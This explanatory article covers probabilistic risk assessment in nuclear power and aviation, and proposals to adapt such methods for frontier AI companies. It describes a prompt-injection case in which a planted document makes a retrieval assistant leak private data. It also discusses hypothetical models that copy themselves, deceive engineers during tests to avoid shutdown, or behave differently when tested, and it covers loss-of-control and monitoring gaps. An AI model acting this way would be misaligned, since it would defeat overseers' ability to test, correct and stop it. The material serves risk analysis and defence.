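# Probabilistic risk assessment for frontier AI companies

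## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and how do nuclear power and aviation use it?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex system will cause harm, and how much, by modelling the sequences of events that lead to accidents. It suits systems whose worst accidents, such as reactor meltdowns, are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from past cases alone. Engineers instead break the accident into steps (a pump stops, a valve sticks open), estimate how often each step happens, and combine the estimates. Nuclear regulators in the United States use PRA to judge whether their rules are strict enough. Aircraft makers use its tools to show that a design is safe enough to certify. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that "frontier" AI companies, those that build the most capable models, adopt PRA or a similar method.

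The field's usual definition of risk comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Under this definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the full list of triplets.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" was misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one person both come to 0.01 expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. So analysts often draw a curve instead, showing how often to expect damage at or above each level. Since they are also unsure of the frequencies, they may draw a family of curves, from optimistic to pessimistic.

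### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts do most of the work in a PRA with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Take an invented plant that needs constant cooling. It loses its outside electricity 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average. A diesel generator should then start, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, a battery-driven pump should take over, and that fails 1 time in 1,000. The event tree begins with the power cut and forks at each safeguard. If the generator starts, there is no accident. If the generator fails and the pump runs, there is still no accident. Only the branch where both fail ends badly, and its frequency is the product of the numbers along it:

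0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 per year

That is one accident in 10 million years.

The probabilities at the forks often come from fault trees. For the generator, the analyst writes "does not start" at the top and lists the possible causes underneath: the tank is empty, the starter motor is dead, or someone left a fuel valve shut. Any one of these is enough, so an "OR" gate joins them, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. Where several things must fail together, an "AND" gate joins them, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. The analyst keeps breaking down causes until the tree reaches parts with known failure rates. The analyst can then use the finished tree to identify the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the event at the top.

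Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and often they don't. A single cause can disable several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the generator and the pump sit in the same basement, and in 1 out of 10,000 power cuts a flood has disabled both. The chance of losing both safeguards then rises from 0.00001 to about 0.00011, and the accident frequency rises about elevenfold, to one in roughly 900,000 years. The flood accounts for ten-elevenths of that risk, even though it is rarer than a failure of either machine.

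Including the flood also changes which fixes are worth making. An expensive generator that is ten times as reliable would have cut the original estimate by 90%, but with the flood in the model it cuts the total by only about 8%. Moving the pump upstairs would cut the total by far more.

### The Reactor Safety Study

For decades, engineers designed reactors without such calculations. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes their approach. Designers chose a set of "credible" mishaps, such as a burst coolant pipe or a loss of outside power, and added safety features so the plant could survive each one. They left out events they considered possible but not credible, such as a meteor strike. Engineers call such fixed rules deterministic.

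Early attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents went badly. General Electric, which ran weapons reactors for the government, proposed a "chain of events" calculation in 1953 and admitted in 1964 that its efforts had failed. When the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was working on a new accident study in 1965, a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> and 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> per year. The lower probability implies that a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission attributed the error largely to common-cause failures, which nobody knew how to estimate, and never published the study.

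*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people who spent over three years on it and analysed two American reactors in detail. They found that accidents were more likely than experts had expected, but that most would do less damage. Small coolant leaks also mattered much more than people had thought, and the giant pipe break that had dominated safety planning mattered less.

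The NRC initially called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". A review group led by the physicist Hal Lewis then spent a year examining it. Bartel recounts that the group liked the method but concluded that the report badly understated its uncertainty and that the executive summary claimed far more than the analysis could support. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and conceded that the original peer review had been inadequate.

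Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, coolant drained away, and part of the core melted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. The study only partly deserved this, because Rasmussen's team had flagged this type of accident, a small leak, but its analysis of a comparable reactor contained no sequence in which operators misread a meter and switched off the pumps they needed.

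### Numerical goals alongside fixed rules

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC set out to define how safe nuclear plants should be. Its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, traces the debate that led to the 1986 policy, which contains two numerical health objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

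Those objectives are hard to apply, because checking them means tracing an accident from a broken part to a death in a nearby town. The NRC therefore also uses simpler benchmarks. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and if it does happen, the containment building should fail no more than one time in ten. In 1993 the NRC gave up on setting a third benchmark, for a "large release" of radiation. Its staff had found that, with the proposed limit of one in a million per year, every definition they tried was orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives the benchmark was supposed to stand for.

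A plant gets its licence by complying with regulations, most of them deterministic, and not by meeting any of these figures. In 1990 the commissioners wrote that PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and the NRC later said in a decision that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The goals help the regulator judge whether the regulations, taken together, are strict enough. PRA has also shown where rules were missing. The 1975 study identified a total loss of electrical power as an important possible cause of disaster, and in 1988 the NRC wrote a rule to address it.

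When the NRC adopted a trial version of the goals in 1983, it left out sabotage, saying there was no basis for measuring the risk. Probabilistic risk assessment works best on pumps and valves, whose failures leave records, and much less well on people who are trying to cause harm.

### Aviation's one in a billion

In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A failure condition is "catastrophic" if it would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe conditions have looser limits of one in 10 million per flight hour for "hazardous" ones and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

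The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic that British officials did in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures combined. Checking the combined probability of every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA still uses the figure because experience in service has been acceptable.

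The limit applies to one failure condition at a time, not to the whole aircraft. It doesn't cover pilot error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew mistakes. It also leaves out most of the airframe's structure and certain violent engine failures, which have their own rules. The FAA adds that its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates.

An aircraft design must do more than meet the probability target. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, so a manufacturer can't argue that a part is so reliable that it needs no backup. Where two systems back each other up, the manufacturer must check whether a tyre burst, a fire or a shared design error could disable both. If experience shows that a failure can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough to make the design acceptable.

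*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit SaferAI, compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. It finds that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other events.

### Predictions against accidents

Core melts have been more frequent than Rasmussen's team predicted. In 1975, the team put the chance of one at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and three accidents had destroyed cores at large commercial plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, a rate about four times the 1975 estimate and twice the NRC's benchmark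 for core damage.

But the rate depends on what one counts. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting ruined cores instead of accidents gives five, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. Leaving out Chernobyl, a Soviet design very different from the American reactors in the study, lowers the rate. Adding the partial melts at small, early reactors raises it. Counting cores also runs into the common-cause problem again, because one tsunami wrecked all three Fukushima reactors and treating them as independent events would exaggerate the evidence.

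There are also very few accidents to count. If the true rate had been one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, chance alone would have produced three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years about 18% of the time. At one per 20,000, it would have done so about 4% of the time. The record therefore fits poorly with the 1975 estimate applied worldwide, though an analysis of two American plants can't support applying it that widely. Nor can the record show whether a given plant meets the NRC's benchmark. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group and later directed research at the NRC, has said that the study's frequencies were "more or less right", as Bartel reports. He knows the work well, but he isn't a detached observer. A larger NRC study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, found American plants somewhat safer than the 1975 study had, but its result is also a calculation rather than a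 count of accidents.

The more serious weakness is that an assessment can leave out a scenario, or list it and then dismiss it. The 1975 study concentrated on failures inside a plant running at full power, and the Lewis group faulted its treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error. In March 1975, months before the study's final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Equipment that looked independent on a diagram had cables running along the same route, so a single fire could disable all of it.

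The Fukushima accident showed the same problem on a larger scale. After the earthquake, emergency power ran the reactors' cooling systems as planned. Then a tsunami far higher than the plant's defences disabled emergency power and other vital systems, and three cores melted. PRA can account for such events, and NRC analysts had modelled earthquakes and floods at American plants by 1990. But an analysis that omits a very large tsunami, or treats it as far too rare, will underestimate the total risk however carefully it models the plant's equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, also objected that plant risk studies were too optimistic because they considered only damage to the reactor core and ignored the pools of spent fuel nearby.

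Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint that no list of failures is ever complete by proposing a category called "other". Its frequency would be estimated from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This is better than assuming the frequency is zero, but it gives little reassurance. If 3,000 reactor-years pass without a surprise, standard statistics rule out (at 95% confidence) only rates above about 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, which is ten times the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Their stronger reply is that whatever society builds instead of a reactor will have unlisted failures too, so incompleteness alone is no argument for the alternative.

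### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Even a perfect estimate of a plant's risk would not show whether the plant should run. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable when considered in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. Even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely, and a larger risk may be acceptable if it brings a large benefit. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) similarly argues that probabilities can inform a judgement about what is tolerable but cannot settle it.

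The NRC's goals are full of such judgements. The commissioners did not calculate the figure of 0.1%, but chose it as low enough that people living near a plant would have no special cause for concern. In 1980, the NRC's safety advisers had made an earlier proposal that compared nuclear power with coal. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and suggested that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a target below 2. They also suggested spending up to $1 million to prevent one delayed cancer death and $5 million to prevent one early death. Engineers can estimate the number of deaths, but how much to spend on preventing each one is a political choice. A limit like the 0.1% figure, which states the most risk that an organisation or regulator will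 accept, is called a risk tolerance.

### How AI safety frameworks work

AI companies mostly manage severe risks without either number. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published safety frameworks, which are their policies for severe risks. (Anthropic calls its own a responsible scaling policy.) The frameworks use if-then rules. The company defines a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, and tests new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put specified safeguards in place, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests.

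The company is like an operator of the invented plant who has bought a generator and a pump in case of power cuts but has not estimated how often both will fail. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring what models can do, and they argue that such scores are inputs to a risk model rather than its output. A score leaves out who would misuse the model, against what target, and how the harm would follow. A company with this kind of framework knows when to add a safeguard, but has no estimate of how much harm the safeguard would fail to prevent. Using PRA to produce that estimate is not straightforward, because analysts using it have to specify a system's failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for today's language models.

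## Which of these methods have been proposed for AI companies?

In 2023, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, went looking for risk methods that AI companies could borrow from older industries. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, started from an international standard that lists common techniques, then searched finance, aviation, nuclear power and biology laboratories for more. They found over 100. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of mental tasks.)

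Four criteria narrowed the list. A technique had to apply to risks to society, not just to the company's business, and it had to take rare but enormous losses into account. Koessler and Schuett dropped techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, because they saw no routine task at an AI company that could cause a catastrophe if someone botched it. They also dropped most techniques designed for checking hardware. From what remained they picked ten, which serve three purposes:

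- To find risks, a company can use scenario analysis (imagine several futures and look for the dangers in each), the fishbone method (start from a bad outcome and keep asking how it might come about), or typologies and taxonomies (sort the known risks into categories and look for gaps).
- To analyse risks, it can use causal mapping, the Delphi technique (experts give estimates, read each other's reasoning and revise), cross-impact analysis (experts estimate how much one event would change the odds of another), bow tie analysis, or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).
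- To decide whether a risk is acceptable, it can use checklists or risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood against severity.

Koessler and Schuett did not list fault trees and event trees, the main methods in a nuclear PRA, as separate techniques because they thought the trees were probably too simple. The trees reduce a risk to yes-or-no events in straight chains of cause and effect, whereas an AI catastrophe would probably involve interacting technical, economic and political factors. They included the trees only as parts of other techniques. They also preferred qualitative methods to quantitative ones because the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to estimate, though they said companies should at least attempt numbers. So although their review draws on the nuclear industry, they weren't arguing for copying nuclear PRA.

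Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum were more optimistic about the trees in 2017. They recommended both kinds for assessing AI catastrophe, and applied fault trees to a superintelligence takeover, in which one extremely capable AI escapes human control and destroys humanity. That scenario suits a fault tree unusually well because it has a single system and a single event to put at the top. A fault tree can't represent the feedback loop in a race between companies, where each one's haste makes the others hurry too.

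### Bow ties and control loops

A bow tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst then adds preventive safeguards between the causes and the event, and reactive safeguards between the event and its consequences.

One of Koessler and Schuett's examples is a model that copies itself during training. It might do this if it has access to the training software or persuades someone to give it access. Preventive safeguards include cutting the model off from outside networks and requiring several people to approve any access. If the model copies itself, the off switch might not work on the copies, or nobody might notice them. Reactive safeguards include automated searches for copies and a plan for responding to the incident.

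The diagram is quick to draw and shows where a safeguard is missing, but it shows the safeguards as if they were independent. In this example, access controls appear on both sides, so a model that got around them would weaken both prevention and response. A company that only counted the barriers in its diagram would miss this common-cause failure.

STPA is based on the idea that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them, then maps who or what gives commands and what feedback they get. For each command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe to omit it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen. For instance, when an aircraft lands, its wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero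 while the anti-skid system is working, which can mislead two separate brake controllers in the same way. The brakes may then not work when the crew needs them, even though no part has broken.

If a company applied STPA to the training of a powerful new model, the loss would be the model escaping human control. The engineers can give a shutdown command, and their feedback comes from tests they run during training. If the model deceives them during these tests, the engineers could follow every rule and still not shut it down. A researcher might also become convinced over many conversations that the model is conscious, and secretly connect it to the internet. Koessler and Schuett suggested that companies begin with bow ties and save STPA for complex problems, because it takes a long time to learn and apply. They also noted that its value is disputed. Its inventors say it finds more causes of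 accidents than other methods, but it may just find different ones.

### The PRA for AI framework

The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a US nonprofit project, has gone further and tried to adapt PRA as a whole. The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of a system's "aspects" instead of a list of its possible failures. The aspects fall into four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do (such as use the internet), and the parts of life where harm could occur. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level with everything else held fixed, and ask what harm would become possible. They have to consider harm from dangerous things the system does well, in addition to harm from its mistakes.

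The assessors then trace pathways forward from an aspect to a harm, and backward from a harm to the aspects that could produce it. Fault trees and event trees are among the tools they can use here. In its simplest form, the calculation for a pathway is:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if it is misused)

One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant that answers questions by looking things up in a store of documents. An attacker slips in a document with hidden instructions. The assistant adds it to the store, retrieves it later during a routine query, and follows the instructions by sending private data to an outsider. An assessor tracing backward would start from the leaked data and ask what could have made the assistant send it.

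The paper gives no probabilities for this case, so the following ones are invented. The assistant takes in outside documents, so the first term is 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone plants such a document within a year, and a 30% chance that a planted document gets past the filters and causes a leak. The chance of a leak is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 15% a year. The second and third terms are conditional probabilities, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but someone still has to estimate them. If testers had got past a similar filter in 30% of their attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would count that as partial evidence for the last term and consider how closely the test resembled real use.

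The assessor places the 15% in one of nine likelihood bands instead of reporting it directly. The highest band runs from 1 in 10 to even odds, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. The bands are so wide that rough guesses are often good enough. In this example, any chance of a planted document above about one in three gives the same top band. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and a leak from one company would presumably sit near the bottom. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

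A report card then shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects, and the highest overall. This keeps one high-risk scenario from being hidden by an average, but it differs from nuclear practice, where analysts add up the frequencies of different accident sequences. A system with a hundred separate scenarios at level 6 gets the same top score as a system with one. A second table counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, so a careful reader could spot the difference.

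CARMA has reported no assessment of a real AI model, so the method can't yet be judged by its results. Its project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, offers an alpha version of the workbook from November 2024, and the 2025 paper describes that workbook as still in initial user testing. Outside experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks scenarios into steps, but wanted exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. That seems reasonable, since Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different assessors may not get the same numbers. They argue that a rough look at the whole range of risks is more useful than a precise answer about a minor one. More broadly, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established risk methods on frontier AI as still "comparatively limited".

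### Guarantees for the worst outcomes

Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on measuring and managing AI risk, argued that AI should follow older industries in using fixed guarantees against outcomes society finds unacceptable and probabilities for the rest. In one version of the proposal, regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance set in advance.

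These guarantees would be hard to provide for today's AI models. An aircraft maker can check that no single failure is catastrophic because its engineers designed the parts and know how they connect. AI developers lack that knowledge of their models because training sets a model's billions of internal values automatically. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until that research succeeds, their proposal lacks guarantees for the outcomes where they consider probabilities insufficient.

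### Failures that nobody has listed

The main objection to PRA for AI is that it requires a list of possible failures, which nobody can write for a general-purpose system. A reactor has known parts and one purpose, whereas people use a language model for almost anything. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model's failures can also be hard to spot because the output may not reveal the error. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar point, comparing the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

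Hidden failures also make the estimates less reliable for risks that *are* on the list. Unlike a pump, some AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Tests therefore show only the minimum a model can do. The CARMA framework lets assessors lower a likelihood when there is evidence that a system lacks a necessary ability, but the paper warns that failing to bring out an ability in a test doesn't prove it is absent. If this makes the first term in the formula too low, the result will be too low as well.

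Wisakanto and colleagues reply that working through aspects reveals dangers that a list of familiar threats would miss, though they don't claim it will find everything. They also note that current safety tests rely on harm scenarios chosen in advance. This is a fair point, because a company that tests only for the dangers it has thought of can also miss others, and dropping PRA won't solve that problem.

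Another reply, from the essay *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, is that even poor estimates made nuclear safety claims easier to check, because analysts had to state their assumptions and reviewers could then challenge them. Reviewers of the 1975 reactor study did so. This supports writing assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting estimates are reliable. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that analysts with little evidence can express uncertainty in other ways, without asking experts for probabilities.

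The objection is stronger for some risks than for others. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) contrast cyberattacks with loss of control, which they define as people no longer being able to check, reverse or stop what AI does inside a company in time to prevent serious harm. SaferAI could quantify the risk of cyberattacks because security researchers have catalogued the steps involved and have decades of data on attackers. Loss of control has no agreed set of steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. Carlucci and colleagues also rejected fault trees, event trees and bow ties for this risk, because control could be lost gradually, without any single event from which to start the diagram.

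Some researchers have turned to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and two related methods. Analysts using STPA identify what is supposed to keep the system within safe limits and how that control could fail, without having to list everything a model might do wrong.

Researchers have begun to try STPA on frontier AI. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that the method could identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), Steve Barrett (not the Barrett of the 2017 fault trees), Bruvere and colleagues wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their paper covers only a simple control system and leaves out groups of AI agents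 and systems that improve themselves.

The trial by Carlucci and colleagues is the closest to how AI companies now work. They used public documents to model a generic company whose AI agents write its code, and assumed it already had monitoring, restricted access and human review. Reviewing agents' code is arguably the kind of routine but critical task that Koessler and Schuett couldn't find in 2023. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or open questions in the published rules alone. For instance, the documents named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody who could scale it back or order a pause. They also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough, given how fast the agents act.

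A benchmark score would not reveal these gaps, and neither would a fault tree that assumed someone was in charge of the off switch. But the gaps are in public documents, and a real company may well have filled them internally. STPA also depends on judgement, because analysts choose which losses matter and where the system ends. Carlucci and colleagues expect that another team would identify a different set of hazards, so STPA can miss things too. It doesn't estimate likelihood, so a company that found 50 gaps would not learn from STPA which one is most likely to cause a disaster.

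## How is AI risk turned into a number, and how reliable is the number?

In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for estimating how likely different AI dangers are. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues) sets out six steps for turning an AI model's test scores into an estimate of yearly harm. The method produces a dollar figure with a range around it, whereas CARMA's framework sorts risks into broad bands. Murray, Barrett and colleagues think the method could also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

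### From a test score to a yearly cost

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the analysts favour realistic ones that have been common in the past and in which AI seems likely to help the attacker.

Second, they split each scenario into factors:

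yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

An attack has several steps and all of them must succeed, so the analysts break the probability of success down further, using the chain rule:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × ...

The vertical bar means "given". If half of all attempts pass the first step, a fifth of those pass the second, and a fifth of *those* pass the third, then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, of all attempts succeed. As in CARMA's formula, these are conditional probabilities, so experts must estimate each one using only the attempts that reached that step. Attackers who reach the third step are probably more skilled than average. An expert who pictures an average attacker there might say 10% instead of 20%, which would halve the estimated risk.

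Third, the analysts set a baseline, which is the value each factor would have if attackers had no useful AI. They draw on incident reports, government and police statistics, and data from security companies. An outside expert then reviews each scenario. To test this process, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. That's encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and honest mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

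Fourth, they pick key risk indicators, measurable stand-ins for the level of risk. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap to run and anyone can apply them to a new AI model. For cyberattacks, it considered 24 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

Fifth, experts estimate the uplift, or how much AI would raise each factor. For each of about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate the factor assuming that attackers have full use of an AI model that can reliably solve that task but no harder ones. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. As in other Delphi studies, they then discuss and revise their answers.

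Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others.

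### How errors carry through

An invented example shows how the factors combine. The multipliers in the third column are the experts' estimates of uplift.

| Factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 1.3 | 130 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | 1.2 | $600,000 |
| Yearly harm | $10 million | about 2.8 | about $28 million |

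The total nearly triples even though no factor rises by more than half. Errors in the factors multiply in the same way. If AI actually triples the probability of success instead of raising it by half, the yearly harm is $56 million. If all four multipliers are double their true values, the total is 16 times its true value.

Errors in the baseline affect comparisons less. If the baseline should be 300 attackers, both totals triple, but AI still multiplies the harm by 2.8. So the ratio can be roughly right even when nobody knows how many attackers there are.

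The total is also an average, so a few extreme possibilities can dominate it. If three draws of the simulation give $15 million, $20 million and $150 million, the average is about $62 million, although two draws are far below that. The range around the total reflects the experts' uncertainty about average harm. It doesn't show how much worse than average a bad year could be, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately.

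### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It includes human estimates of uplift for only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. Each was asked for about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds.

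For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

With the AI capabilities of October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from additional attackers, and in others mostly from attacks becoming more likely to succeed or more damaging.

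Amateur phishing had the largest increase at October 2025 capabilities. The reasons given in the language model's output were that AI can write personalised emails and gather information about targets. But neither benchmark tests those skills, and the researchers acknowledge that they lacked a benchmark for deceiving people. This increase therefore depends little on the benchmark scores it was supposed to be based on.

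In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, estimated risk *fell* when attackers had AI. Part of the explanation is that the language model's answers described the AI tools of the time as more likely to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down than to help them. The rest is a quirk of the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation calculates an average from the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value:

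average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the baseline for harm per attack has a best guess of $1 million and a range from zero to $10 million, the average is about $2.3 million. If the language model then raises the best guess to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million, the average drops to $1.15 million. The estimated harm halves even though the best guess went up. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in these scenarios, so some of the fall in estimated harm came from the change in ranges rather than from any effect of AI.

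The ransomware scenario had human estimates to compare with the language model's. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per success were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low, because they are multiplied together. In the study, the human and model estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

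The human estimates aren't a reliable standard for comparison either. One person gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Some of the people who disagreed most with the group gave suitably wide ranges, but others did not. The language model also made logical errors. It sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, although the prompt specified that this model could also solve all the easier ones.

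Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which safeguards to prioritise. Comparisons are more defensible, but they may also be unreliable. In the two cases where the estimated risk fell, the arithmetic may have affected even the direction of the change.

It is also hard to tell whether the totals are too high or too low. The scenarios assume that attackers can get around every safeguard on the AI model, and they leave out new defences, both of which push the estimates up. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and none involves a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet.

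### When AI models outgrow the benchmarks

The study's "current" estimates quickly became outdated because their October 2025 setting no longer describes the best AI models of late 2026. In May 2024, GPT-4o, then the best-known model, solved 12.5% of Cybench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60% that autumn.

The method can accommodate improvements in AI models up to a point, because the experts have already estimated the risk from models that can solve harder tasks. An analyst with a new score can look up the matching estimate without asking the experts again. But the scale ends at the hardest task, so two models that solve every task get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. SaferAI's rules call for benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, so analysts must replace a benchmark once models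 master it.

Replacing one takes more work than running a new test, because experts must estimate what each new task implies for each factor. A single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. A language model could do this much faster, which is a large part of its appeal. But in their September 2026 workshop paper, which drew on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk they are supposed to measure. The estimates may also become more biased as language models become more capable. Agreement between several simulated experts is weak evidence when the same model simulates all of them.

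### Networks of causes

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley recommend a different structure, the Bayesian network, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain conditions joined by arrows. Each condition has a table of probabilities that depend on the conditions pointing to it, and new evidence about one condition changes the probabilities of the others.

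Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that an AI model can give attackers expert-level help. They put the chance of intolerable harm at 50% if it can and 5% if it can't, which makes the overall chance 14%. Testers then get expert-level help from the model, a result they would expect 80% of the time if it has the ability and, because tests can mislead, 10% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the model has the ability rises to 67%, and the chance of intolerable harm rises to 35%.

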